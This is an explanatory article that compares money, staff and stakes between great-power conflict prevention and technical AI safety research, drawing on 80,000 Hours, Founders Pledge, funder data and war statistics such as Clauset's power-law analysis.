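# Dividing effort between preventing great-power war and technical AI safety

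## What is being divided, and who divides it

Great powers are states with global interests and the military strength to defend them. Today the term mainly means the United States, China and Russia, and some studies add India. These states compete over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), which creates at least two dangers. Rivals could go to war, or developers could rush and build AI systems that act against human intentions and that people can no longer correct or stop. Researchers call the second danger loss of control.

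Conflict prevention is work that makes war between great powers less likely or less destructive. It consists of diplomacy, arms control, crisis management, unofficial dialogue and the research behind them. Technical AI safety is research and engineering that make AI systems behave as intended and let people detect and correct unintended behaviour. Both fields are short of some kinds of funding and some kinds of skilled people. Since about 2018, a small literature, much of it from organisations that advise donors and jobseekers, has asked whether each field receives a proportionate share of effort.

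### The work itself

The central part of technical safety is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, which helps people find work on pressing global problems, says the field ranges from empirical to theoretical work. Empirical researchers experiment on existing models. They test whether a model can deceive or manipulate people, examine its inner workings to learn why it behaves as it does, or design safeguards that would prevent harm even from an unsafe model. Theorists prove theorems and reason about systems that nobody has built yet. OpenAI's job advertisement *Researcher, Alignment Science* describes a team with a narrower focus, which studies how to train models to understand what a user is asking for, act on it within safety constraints, verify what they did and report their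 limitations honestly.

A technical AI safety researcher's ordinary week is mostly screen work and conversation. *What is it like doing AI safety work*, a set of portraits from before 2025, describes one researcher who spends about six hours coding, one reading and one or two in conversation on days of empirical work. On theory days, he splits his time about equally between reading, writing and thinking. Another, William Saunders, then at OpenAI, had meetings on three days a week and tried to keep the other two free. The coding work has probably changed since then, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes AI coding agents as playing a crucial role in AI engineering.

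Conflict prevention is harder to picture because its practitioners work in so many places. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* recounts how an American U-2 pilot got lost near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace on 27 October 1962, near the peak of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both sides sent up fighters, the American ones with nuclear arms, and the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev wrote to President Kennedy to ask whether this was a provocation. Some practitioners negotiate crisis channels so that one government can ask another such a question and get a credible answer in time. They agree with the other side on hotlines and procedures, then keep them working through years when nobody needs them. Thomas Schelling's research on the subject helped bring about the Moscow–Washington hotline after the crisis.

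An arms-control analyst studies proposals for international limits on nuclear weapons, bioweapons and, more recently, military AI. The analyst may also study how a state's own controls could fail, for example if leaders mistook a false alarm from a malfunctioning warning system for an attack. An organiser of unofficial dialogue, or Track II diplomacy, brings together scientists, businesspeople or others from rival states who do not speak for their governments. The organiser needs to know both countries and often both languages, and the work matters most when official channels have closed. According to 80,000 Hours, such talks contributed to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

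A safety researcher can often learn within days whether a method changed a model's behaviour, but a diplomat may never learn whether their work prevented a war.

### Preventing war, negotiating about AI, governing AI at home

A hotline lowers the danger of war whatever the quarrel is about, whether Taiwan or a lost aircraft. Negotiating about AI is a separate activity that would produce something like a moratorium on the most advanced systems or an international agency to regulate them. Such an agreement might leave the dispute over Taiwan unchanged. Domestic AI governance is also separate, and consists of the laws and institutions through which a state constrains its own developers. Foreign rivalry still affects it. Rendall and colleagues point out that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors.

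Some proposals belong partly to both fields. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers whether the United States could make preventive war, which is war begun to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, less likely by showing restraint over AI systems that would let it overpower its adversaries. Such restraint concerns AI but aims at peace, and it could achieve that aim without making any American system better aligned. Joint safety research between rivals is more clearly a mix of the two. Rendall and colleagues favour it because it might succeed where other agreements fail, and because it would raise the chance that whoever first deploys a superhuman system knows how to align it. Counting all such work as diplomacy, or all of it as AI safety, can overstate how much effort that field receives.

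### The next unit of effort

Even if everyone agreed that war was the worse of the two dangers, that would not settle where the next researcher or the next million dollars should go. That depends on the marginal return, which is the good done by one more unit of money or labour. If thousands of people already work on a problem, they have probably taken the best opportunities, so the marginal return can be far below the average return on the money and labour already committed.

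80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks that quantity into three parts. Scale is the good that would come from solving the problem. Tractability, which the framework calls solvability, is the fraction of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve. Neglectedness depends on how little effort the problem receives now. The essay *Against neglectedness* sets the three out as ratios, and multiplied together they give the marginal return:

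good done per extra unit = (good done ÷ % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved ÷ % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources ÷ extra unit)

For example, if 10,000 people worked on one problem and 1,000 on another, a recruit would add 0.01% to the first workforce and 0.1% to the second. If the two problems were equally tractable, the first would have to be ten times as large for the recruit to do as much good there.

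Several weaknesses of the method bear directly on this comparison. As 80,000 Hours concedes, neglect is a good sign only when others have passed a problem over for bad reasons; *Against neglectedness* goes further and argues that the organisation gives the factor too much weight. A narrow, well-chosen problem also tends to score better than a broad one, so "combating malaria" looks more pressing than "global health". Alignment is a fairly narrow label and great-power war a very broad one, which tilts the comparison towards alignment. The gap might look quite different if alignment were compared with, for instance, crisis communication between Washington and Beijing. Finally, the framework usually counts only people who work on a problem deliberately, and allows for everyone else's indirect effort in the tractability score. For war, that indirect effort comes from a great many people whose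 ordinary business depends on peace.

Most of this literature measures scale by the risk of existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The definition covers a collapse of civilisation from which the survivors never recovered, but not a war that killed tens of millions and left the rest able to rebuild.

A risk factor is a condition that raises the probability of several catastrophes without being one itself. In *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, Tse (2018) compared great-power conflict to tobacco, which contributes to deaths from many diseases.

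Tension between states is the risk factor that complicates the calculation. If diplomats reduce it, they may also reduce the pressure on AI developers to neglect safety, so some of the benefit of their work belongs under AI risk. An analyst who leaves out that benefit undervalues diplomacy, but one who credits all of it to diplomacy and also includes it in the stakes of technical safety counts it twice.

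### What "proportionate" could mean

Dividing effort can mean at least three things. The simplest is matching effort to risk, so that a catastrophe with twice the expected loss of another gets twice the resources. Economists would more naturally equalize marginal returns, so that no one could do more good by moving a unit of effort from one side to the other. A third meaning is dividing attention, or how much politicians, scholars and the press talk about each danger.

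The first two are closer than they look. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically, so that each doubling of effort buys about the same amount of progress. Write *S* for a problem's scale, *k* for its tractability and *R* for the resources it receives. The good done is then *S* × *k* × ln *R*, and the marginal return is *S* × *k* ÷ *R*. Two problems have equal marginal returns when

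*R*₁ ÷ *R*₂ = (*S*₁ × *k*₁) ÷ (*S*₂ × *k*₂)

If the two problems are equally tractable, the *k*s cancel and effort should be proportional to risk. If the stakes were equal but war prevention were half as tractable as safety research, war prevention should get half as much effort as safety research, or a third of the total. This result holds only as far as the logarithm does, and it treats the two problems as independent, whereas a risk factor by definition affects other risks. Still, it shows that people who agree about the risks can disagree about how to divide effort because they disagree about *k*.

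80,000 Hours calls the division of effort across the whole world a "world portfolio". The approach is to work out the ideal allocation across all problems, then see which problems fall furthest short of it. A person with one career does best to pick one of those problems that suits them. A big group should spread out, because its members would otherwise use up the good openings in any one field.

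Attention is a poor guide to either of the other readings. International relations scholars have written a good deal about AI and war, but Rendall and colleagues find that they have focused overwhelmingly on "narrow" AI, which performs only specific functions, and much less on systems that could match or exceed people's general abilities. In 2018, Tse complained that most such scholars ignored emerging technologies. Public conversation, by contrast, can make the effort going into AI safety seem larger than it is. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* notes that it can feel as if all anyone talks about is AI, while probably only around 1,000 people work on alignment and control.

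### Who decides

No single office controls both budgets. Governments employ the diplomats, and in the United States the appropriations committees of Congress determine what each agency may spend. A foreign ministry cannot use its embassies for machine-learning research. AI companies employ many of the safety researchers because the research needs the models they build. A company can move engineers between safety and product work, but cutting its alignment team would not fund a crisis hotline between governments.

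Foundations have the most freedom to choose what they fund. They can support an AI safety laboratory one year and an unofficial dialogue the next, though they cannot sign a treaty or order a military to change its alert procedures. Tse saw a particular opportunity for them in research on nuclear weapons policy, because governments commission most of it and may tie it to national interests, whereas independent funders can support work that considers the wider public.

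People move between the two fields even less easily than money does. Technical safety work requires a quantitative background and usually programming, and a shortage of managers limits how fast the field can absorb recruits. Foreign policy careers in the United States often run through a graduate degree and a fellowship in Washington, and much national-security work is closed to non-citizens. 80,000 Hours suggests that a person may have 100 times the impact in a role that fits them better. If that is even roughly right, fit will matter more than most differences between problems for anyone already trained. The choice arises mainly for resources that could still go to either field, such as an uncommitted grant, new public money, a student who has not yet specialised, or a political scientist who could study either deterrence or AI.

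### How the question arose

Brian Tse made the case for work on preventing great-power conflict at a 2018 London conference on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. He suggested that great-power conflict might be a "Cause X", a major problem that the movement knew about but had set aside for bad reasons. He granted that governments, universities and peace movements already gave the subject a lot of attention, but he saw gaps in narrower areas, especially where new technologies might upset relations between states. He said he was unsure whether anyone could do much about the problem, and he mainly recommended more research.

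Stephen Clare began studying the question in 2021 for Founders Pledge, which advises philanthropic donors. Its *Great power conflict report* traced five routes from international tension to existential catastrophe. It concluded that most of the risk ran through failed cooperation or dangerous new technology, including advanced AI, neither of which requires open fighting. This ranking is an informed guess based on subjective estimates, but it led the report to steer donors towards diplomacy and research on emerging technologies, and to single out Track II work as highly neglected. The report left a firmer comparison with other fields, such as biosecurity, to later research.

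Clare's later work for 80,000 Hours came closer to making that comparison. In an earlier rating, preserved in *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights*, 80,000 Hours considered work on the problem among the best known ways to improve the long-term future, but less pressing than its top priorities, mainly because the problem seemed less neglected and harder to solve. The current rating is still "Recommended", but 80,000 Hours has dropped that qualification and now counts great-power war among the top problems humanity will face as it develops advanced AI. Its advice has changed less. It still says that direct work on AI, bioweapons or nuclear weapons may do more good, and the profile includes a rough guess that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk by the same amount.

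80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) then folded nuclear weapons into great-power conflict and combined the organisation's separate categories into a more unified ranking. When Small Wars Journal (2026) reprinted the list in January, power-seeking AI ranked first and great-power conflict fifth. The organisation's own warning about broad definitions implies that the expanded great-power conflict category could look less pressing than some of its parts. The list also reflects 80,000 Hours' decision in April 2025 to focus on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most cognitive tasks as well as people). The organisation no longer actively investigates issues unrelated to that transition. It says it is pretty sure the list's exact order is wrong in at least some ways.

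## How much money and labour each kind of work receives

One common argument for putting technical AI safety ahead of conflict prevention is that far fewer people work on it. 80,000 Hours assumed that the US government employs about 250,000 people on issues broadly related to great-power war, and that 5% of their effort goes to the problems in its profile, such as crisis management, deterrence and the control of nuclear weapons. That is the equivalent of 12,500 people. It applied the same 5% to an assumed 10,000 people in think tanks and universities, which adds 500 and brings the total to about 13,000. 80,000 Hours compared this with its older estimate of about 400 people working on existential risks from advanced AI, a ratio of more than 30 to 1.

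### How far the headcount can be trusted

The figures of 250,000 officials and 10,000 scholars are estimates rather than counts, and the 5% is a guess. 80,000 Hours also cites firmer membership numbers: about 13,000 for the US Foreign Service (which matches the total above only by coincidence), over 5,000 for the Council on Foreign Relations and over 7,000 for the International Studies Association. The profession is clearly large, but it includes people whose work has little to do with preventing great-power war, such as consular officers who issue visas and scholars of trade law.

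The two counts also use different criteria. The 400 includes only people who work on existential risk, while the 13,000 includes people who work on sanctions or deterrence without considering human extinction. 80,000 Hours says that probably only a small number of the 13,000 focus on the worst outcomes. However, most of the 13,000 work for a single government, and 80,000 Hours thinks that diplomats, civil servants, researchers and advocates in other countries could double or triple the total.

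The figure of 400 is out of date. The online reference work *Safety Research & Resources* cites a 2025 count that found about 600 full-time equivalents (full-time jobs, or part-time jobs that add up to one) in technical AI safety and about 500 in AI governance and policy. An earlier version of the count found about 300 and 100 in 2022, so technical safety doubled in three years and governance and policy grew fivefold.

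The comparison changes a good deal with the new count and with smaller shares than 5%:

| Share of the 260,000 who work on great-power war | People | For each technical AI safety worker (600) | For each AI safety worker of any kind (1,100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13,000 | 22 | 12 |
| 1% | 2,600 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 0.5% | 1,300 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The two fields would be equal in size if the share were about 0.23%, counting only technical staff on the AI side. If including other countries tripled the number of people in conflict prevention, the share would have to be below 0.08%. War prevention therefore probably employs more people, but a ratio of two to one is about as easy to defend as a ratio of 22 to one. A tenfold error in the headcount would cause a tenfold error in the estimated marginal return.

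The AI count is also incomplete. It covers only staff at organisations its author identified as working on AI safety, so it omits people elsewhere, many of them academics, who do similar work under another name. It also omits many Chinese research groups. It includes only 15 technical staff at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, and it excludes people who split their week between safety and other machine-learning research. A smaller error inflates the count, because some listed organisations also employ people who work on AI ethics or the humanities.

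*Safety Research & Resources* also cites a newer 80,000 Hours estimate that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at the big companies and in universities. If that meant 3,000, the original 13,000 would outnumber them by only about four to one, and if only 1% of foreign-policy professionals were counted, the AI side would be slightly larger. But counting everyone who works on AI risk and so few foreign-policy professionals would repeat the original mistake in the opposite direction.

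### Money for AI safety

Philanthropic money for AI safety is growing much faster than staff numbers. Manifund, a platform for charitable projects, lists the main donors in its regularly updated *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The largest by far is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund puts Coefficient's giving at $409 million in 2025 and expects $1 billion in 2026.

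The bulletin's entries add up to about $566 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. These totals are a little too high because some donors give to others on the list, so their money is counted twice. Several of the 2026 figures are also guesses or upper limits. The Swiss foundation Macroscopic, for instance, plans to give up to $100 million, but that includes grants for animal welfare. Even if the true 2026 total were a quarter lower, AI safety philanthropy would still have more than doubled in a year.

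Some of this money pays for work other than technical research. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving combines $324.3 million from a fund for AI with $85 million from one for global catastrophic risks in general. Coefficient's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives figures for only technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (recruiting and training people). Coefficient committed $168 million to these in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and says it is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. These figures are the closest to a total for technical work, although some people trained through fieldbuilding grants will go into governance.

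These are commitments, and some will take years to spend. Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress and does little safety research in the strict sense, is to receive $68 million over three years. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

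The other donors are harder to classify, except for Schmidt Sciences, which gave about $10 million to 27 academic research projects that are plainly technical. Jaan Tallinn, the original donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, lists liability laws, speed limits on AI development, off-switches and hardware controls among his priorities. The fund recommended $34.3 million of grants in 2025 and $63.1 million in its main round of 2026. The Astralis Foundation, which aims to move about $100 million in 2026, supports AI governance in Europe and cooperation on AI safety in Asia, including China, so some of the work it funds may be closer to diplomacy than to engineering.

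Governments and companies also spend money on AI safety, though the documented sums are scattered. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million to which companies and foundations contribute. In October 2026, Nvidia promised British researchers computing power that it valued at $250 million over five years. In the United States, the military research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation offer universities awards of about $1.5 million each for work on interpretability, control and robustness. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds about $268 million of venture capital in safety start-ups and concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. Coefficient's growth since then may have made philanthropy the larger source again.

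The biggest omission from donor tables is what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. This includes salaries and computing power, which can cost a great deal when an experiment requires training or running a large model. Any total for AI safety based on grants is therefore too low, perhaps by a wide margin.

Much more philanthropic money could arrive soon. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that stock-market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Giving away a tenth of that each year would provide about $40 billion across all causes. The listings may not go as planned, and nobody knows how much would go to AI safety. Donors may also struggle to place the money. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, most of the capital already on offer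 is waiting for the very few people who can vet projects.

### Money for peace and security

Foundations have long given a small share of their money to peace. A survey by the grants database Candid and the donor association Peace and Security Funders Group (2019) found that 330 foundations gave $435.4 million to peace and security in 2017. Among 1,000 of the largest US foundations, peace and security received 1.2% of nearly $33 billion in grants. The first edition of the survey, *The Peace and Security Funding Index*, found that 288 foundations gave more than $283 million in 2013.

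The index covers work to prevent future conflict, resolve existing conflict or support stability and peace, and sorts this work into 24 issue areas. In 2017, transitional justice received $41.2 million, international development $31.6 million, gender equality $24.3 million and migration $18.8 million. Grants like these may help a country recover from civil war, but they would do little to stop a collision in the Taiwan Strait from escalating.

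The categories closest to great-power war were nuclear issues, which received $48.1 million, and national security, foreign policy and diplomacy, which received $27 million. Together they received at most about $75 million, because the same grant may appear under several headings in the index. Adding all of a separate category for other weapons would bring the figure to $120 million. Peace negotiations received ten grants worth $0.7 million in total.

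The nuclear field then lost one of its main donors, the MacArthur Foundation, which announced in 2021 that it would leave after a final $30 million of grants. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, put private nuclear grants at about $47 million a year, of which MacArthur had provided about $15 million. According to the Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks*, the foundation had given $104 million to 87 organisations since 2014. Its board saw significant evidence that these organisations had influenced policy, but no longer saw a way to reach its goal of ending the production of weapons-usable material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025.

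Toma expected the shortfall after 2023 to be only about $5 million a year, because Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, planned to give about $10 million. She worried more about a possibly irreversible loss of experts and about organisations with few other sources of money.

Yearly totals are too unreliable to show how steep the fall was. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* (2022), a question for forecasters, lists $83.7 million for 2018, $49.8 million for 2019, $33.5 million for 2020 and $27.2 million for 2021. These figures come from the online map that accompanies the index, and the 2021 figure may have been incomplete. The map also shows $72.9 million for 2017, about 50% more than the index reported for that year.

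Donors had been leaving international security for decades before MacArthur did. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a count of 75 foundations making grants in the field in 1984, 55 in 1988 and 25 in 1994. Some donors thought that arms control had stalled, and others turned to terrorism and civil wars after the Cold War. If the first group was right, part of the funding shortage reflects poor prospects rather than an opportunity that others overlooked.

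In April 2025, the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, launched a consortium to bring money back to work on nuclear risk. Axios' *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks* reported that the $10.2 million was for two years and named Longview, PAX sapiens and Founders Pledge as partners. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (January 2026) reported that 12 projects, chosen from nearly 500 applications, received a total of $5.44 million. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*, the proposals the consortium considered promising requested more than $68 million, so the first round covered about 8% of that amount. The consortium held a second call for proposals in May 2026.

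Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), announced the same day, lists 20 recipients, eight of them chosen through the consortium. The two announcements total about $10.7 million, counting the shared grants once. Carnegie calls itself the largest philanthropic funder of nuclear security and has given about $180 million to reduce nuclear dangers since 1983. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution was nearly as large as that total, before adjusting for inflation.

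Governments spend far more on peace than foundations do, but much of that money also goes to conflicts other than great-power war. *Peace & Security Aid in Crisis* (2025), by the Berlin think tank GPPi, uses OECD statistics on non-military aid. It reports that donors cut spending on peacebuilding and prevention by $343 million, or 12%, between 2018 and 2023, which implies that roughly $2.5 billion a year remained. Countries not yet in acute crisis received between $635 million and $845 million in 2023. After the United States dismantled its aid agency, USAID, and other donors made cuts, GPPi warned that global investment in peace and security in 2025 might be 34% below its 2021–2023 average.

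That cut is severe, but it falls mainly on work in places such as Ivory Coast, South Sudan and the Western Balkans, and it need not weaken a crisis channel between Washington and Beijing. Foreign ministries conduct the diplomacy that bears most directly on great-power war as part of their ordinary work, and they seldom give it a separate budget line.

80,000 Hours gives one exception, a State Department programme against the spread of weapons of mass destruction and advanced conventional weapons, which spends about $90 million a year. That is nearly twice the total of private nuclear grants in Toma's estimate. Toma compares those grants with the $63.4 billion that the US government invests each year in nuclear weapons capabilities. Few people would call that investment conflict prevention, except in the sense that a deterrent may prevent war.

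### Which figures can be compared

| | Conflict prevention | AI safety | Is the comparison fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1,300 to 13,000, mostly in the US; assumed shares (80,000 Hours and lower variants) | About 600 technical and 500 other staff in 2025 (*Safety Research & Resources*) | For the direction only; the size of the gap is unknown |
| Philanthropy, broad definition | $435.4 million in 2017 (Candid and the Peace and Security Funders Group) | About $566 million in 2025 (sum of entries from Manifund) | No; the first figure includes development and migration, and is eight years older |
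| Philanthropy, narrow definition | About $47 million a year for nuclear issues, 2014–2020 (Toma) | $351 million in 2025 from one donor (Coefficient Giving) | Yes for the kind of money, though the years differ and nuclear work is only part of conflict prevention |
| New grants in 2026 | About $10.7 million announced in January (Carnegie Corporation of New York) | Over $1 billion expected from one donor (Coefficient Giving) | Only roughly; the first figure omits other donors and later rounds |
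| Government money | $635–845 million of preventive aid in 2023 (GPPi) | Scattered programmes with no total | No; the aid is mostly for other kinds of conflict |

The most useful comparison is the narrow one between philanthropic funds. In 2025, one donor gave more than seven times as much to technical safety and its supporting fields as all private donors together had been giving each year to nuclear issues. Including private money for other parts of conflict prevention would narrow the gap, but the $27 million given for foreign policy and diplomacy in 2017 would not close it.

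A foundation with another $1 million to give might conclude that war prevention is the neglected field. The grant would increase private nuclear funding by about 2%, but would add only about 0.3% to Coefficient's 2025 technical safety portfolio and 0.1% to the one Coefficient expects for 2026.

The conclusion depends on excluding government spending. Suppose governments spend $4 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, a figure chosen for illustration. The extra $1 million would then add 0.025% to the total, less than it would add to Coefficient's portfolio in either year. Even if every private nuclear donor stopped giving, the total would fall by only about 1%. The AI total should also include government spending, and company spending on safety would raise it further by an unknown amount.

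Whether to count government money depends on what the grant would fund. Toma and Tse both value private donors for funding research that is independent of governments, and Toma also values them for funding public education and riskier ideas. Longview's nuclear fund supports unofficial dialogues and mixed ones that include officials. If government money cannot easily replace these activities, $47 million is closer to the right starting point than $4 billion. A grant to improve an official hotline is different, because the governments it connects could pay for the work themselves.

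Staff counts have a similar problem. Thousands of people work in foreign policy, but few of them may know much about advanced AI. 80,000 Hours says that experts who understand both geopolitics and the risks from AI are "sorely needed". Neither of the main headcounts gives a separate figure for these experts.

Recent grants give a rough idea of how little private money goes to this overlap. In January 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology received $400,000 to bring nuclear policy and AI expertise together. A centre at the University of Pennsylvania received $385,000 to study confidence-building between the United States and China as new technologies develop. Search for Common Ground, a peacebuilding organisation, received $450,000 for a platform that uses AI to model how conflicts escalate, though AI is not the subject of the work. Inter Mediate received $440,000 for work on crisis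 channels between nuclear rivals, but the grant's description does not mention AI.

AI donors also fund work where the two fields overlap. Astralis supports cooperation with China, and the German GTR AI Safety Fund, which has €50 million to spend over three to seven years, covers international agreements and verification. Longview entered 2026 with six people making AI grants and four making nuclear ones, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. None of these donors publishes a figure for work that combines AI and crisis management, and a list of grants would not include government officials who already combine the two. Still, of the January awards, only the $400,000 for the Institute for Security and Technology is explicitly meant to combine the two kinds of expertise, so a second grant of that size would double the January total for that purpose.

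## How likely and how harmful each catastrophe is

A neglected field may still deserve less money than a crowded one if much less is at stake. Researchers can estimate the stakes of great-power war partly from five centuries of history, though most of it predates nuclear weapons. Loss of control over AI has no such record, so the estimates come from surveys, forecasts and multi-step arguments.

### How often great powers fight

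Over the past 500 years, great powers have fought about two major wars per century. Clare's profile for 80,000 Hours converts this to a 2% chance each year. If that risk stays constant and each year is independent, the chance of avoiding such a war for the 77 years between 2023 and 2100 is 0.98⁷⁷, or about 21%. The chance of at least one is therefore about 80%.

In this count, the political scientist Jack Levy included only wars that involved at least two-thirds of the great powers and caused more than 1,000 battle deaths per million people. He found ten in five centuries, or two per century. The seven studies he reviewed average 1.5 per century, partly because one of them leaves out the Second World War. Using 1.5% a year instead of 2% lowers the chance of such a war by 2100 from about 80% to 69%.

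The great powers have now gone about 80 years without a war of this kind. At a risk of 2% a year, the chance of a peace that long was about 20%, so it is somewhat surprising but could still be luck.

### The dispute over the long peace

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a lasting decline in war. Those who agree with him point to several changes since 1945. War between nuclear-armed countries would be ruinous. The value of world exports grew almost thirtyfold between 1950 and 2014, so a war would now interrupt much more trade. The share of countries that are democracies rose from under 10% to about half, and democracies almost never fight each other. Bodies such as the United Nations give rivals somewhere to negotiate.

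Of these changes, nuclear deterrence is the most plausible explanation for peace between great powers, although during several Cold War close calls the outcome depended on a few people making decisions under stress. Peace among democracies cannot explain why the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other, because the Soviet Union was not a democracy. It also gives little reason to expect peace with China or Russia today. Trade was booming just before the First World War, so it does not reliably prevent war either.

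The political scientist Bear Braumoeller argued in *Only the Dead* (2019) that the historical data show no lasting decline in how readily wars start or how far they escalate. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, used simulation to test a similar claim on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The wars came from the Correlates of War, a standard database of wars with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He defined large wars as the top quarter by size, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average up to 1939, and every 12.8 years from 1940 to 2003.

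Clauset then kept the real starting dates and gave each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real ones. He repeated this many times to simulate histories in which the underlying risk never changed. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. About 11% contained a cluster of large wars as bad as that of 1914–1939. Clauset estimated that the post-war pattern would have to last roughly another century before it became statistically distinguishable from luck. A news summary of his earlier work, *A statistical look at the probability of future major wars* (2018), gave a figure of 100 to 140 years.

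This is weaker evidence for a constant risk than it may seem. Large wars began half as often after 1940 as before, but the test could not distinguish that drop from chance. Clauset acknowledges that 95 wars are a small sample. If the risk had really halved, that would matter a great deal to someone dividing a budget, but this test would probably miss it. The test also covers all wars between states, and Clauset points out that these may have become rarer among the European powers but more common in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, which would leave the world total unchanged.

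Before 1920, the database counts a country as a state only if it had diplomatic missions with Britain and France, so the early record is largely European. It also starts just after the Napoleonic Wars, when Europe was unusually peaceful. Both features make the past look calmer than it was and could hide a real decline in war.

There is some statistical evidence for a change. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) describes an analysis of battle deaths in which the best estimate for the year of the shift was 1950, the first year of the Korean War, but 1939 and 1965 were also likely candidates. Because the date is so uncertain, it is hard to tell which of the proposed causes was responsible.

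It is possible to give both views some weight. Suppose that, before considering the long peace, someone gave a 65% probability to a constant risk of 2% a year and 35% to the view that the risk fell by four-fifths after 1945, to 0.4%. The chance of 77 peaceful years was 21% on the first view and 73% on the second. Bayes' rule, which reweights hypotheses by how well each predicted the evidence, then reverses the odds, so that constant risk gets 35% and the decline gets 65%. The chance of a major war in the next 77 years is

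0.35 × 79% + 0.65 × 27% ≈ 45%

Clare reports the same 45% for the period to 2100, and 22% for the period to 2050. Changing the starting weights does not change the result much. Starting with 80% confidence in constant risk gives about 55%, and starting with 40% gives about 35%. The assumed size of the decline also matters. If the risk fell by 95% rather than 80%, the original weights would give about 29%.

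### What forecasters expect

Clare estimates about a 30% chance of a great-power war before 2050, which he defines as a war with at least 1,000 battle deaths in a year and at least one of the United States, China, Russia and India on each side. He thinks a third world war or the widespread use of nuclear weapons is much less likely.

This threshold is far lower than Levy's. The Korean War would meet it, because American and Chinese troops fought each other, and by the usual counts so would the 1962 border war between China and India. Two such wars in 80 years suggest a 2.5% chance of one each year, or about 45% by 2050. However, both took place more than 60 years ago, when it was debatable whether China or India was a great power.

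Founders Pledge had also published an estimate of about one in three, but it was for a war at least as large as the Second World War within 100 years. The estimate combined the historical rate, a statistical model of war sizes and a model in which the risk fell after 1945. Treating the two estimates as the same would badly overstate the chance of a world war before 2050.

Clare compared his forecast with those on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. In March 2023, its forecasters gave a 20% chance of a world war with more than 10 million deaths before 2050. In June 2023, they gave a 17% chance of war between the United States and China before 2035, 19% for China and India before 2035, and 20% for the United States and Russia before 2050. If the first two wars were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 33% by 2035, fifteen years before the end of Clare's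 forecast period. Either the forecasters thought those two wars were likely to happen together, or they were more pessimistic than Clare.

Those forecasts are more than three years old. At the end of 2024, the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, surveyed 357 strategists and foresight specialists, and about 40% of them expected another world war by 2035. That figure is the share of respondents who expected a war, not the probability of one. If everyone who answered yes thought the chance was 55% and everyone else thought it was 10%, the average estimate would be 28%. The survey is better evidence that specialists are pessimistic than of how likely a world war is.

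### How large a war could become

Most wars are small, but a few are enormous. The median war in the Correlates of War database caused about 8,000 battle deaths, while the average was 334,000. The Second World War, with nearly 17 million, accounts for about half of all battle deaths in the database. Including civilians, it killed about 66 million people.

Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Clauset finds that the sizes of wars with more than about 7,000 battle deaths are consistent with a power law, in which the probability of a war of size *x* is proportional to *x*^−α, and he estimates α at 1.53. The chance that a war reaches at least size *x* is then proportional to *x*^−0.53, so wars at least ten times as large are only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset illustrates this with human height. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as today, 180 million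 of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

On his model, the chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War is 43% per century. This figure depends heavily on the Second World War itself, the only one of the 95 wars that was that large. At the historical rate, about 52 wars begin each century, and if each has a 1 in 95 chance of being that large, the chance of at least one is also about 43%.

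*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) suggests that escalation may explain the heavy tail. It compares each year's battle deaths in a war with the previous year's, using data from 1946 to 2008. Each further year of a war carried about a 10% risk that deaths would roughly double and a 1% risk that they would rise tenfold or more. Simulated wars reproduced the real distribution of sizes when they could escalate, but not when they kept their initial intensity.

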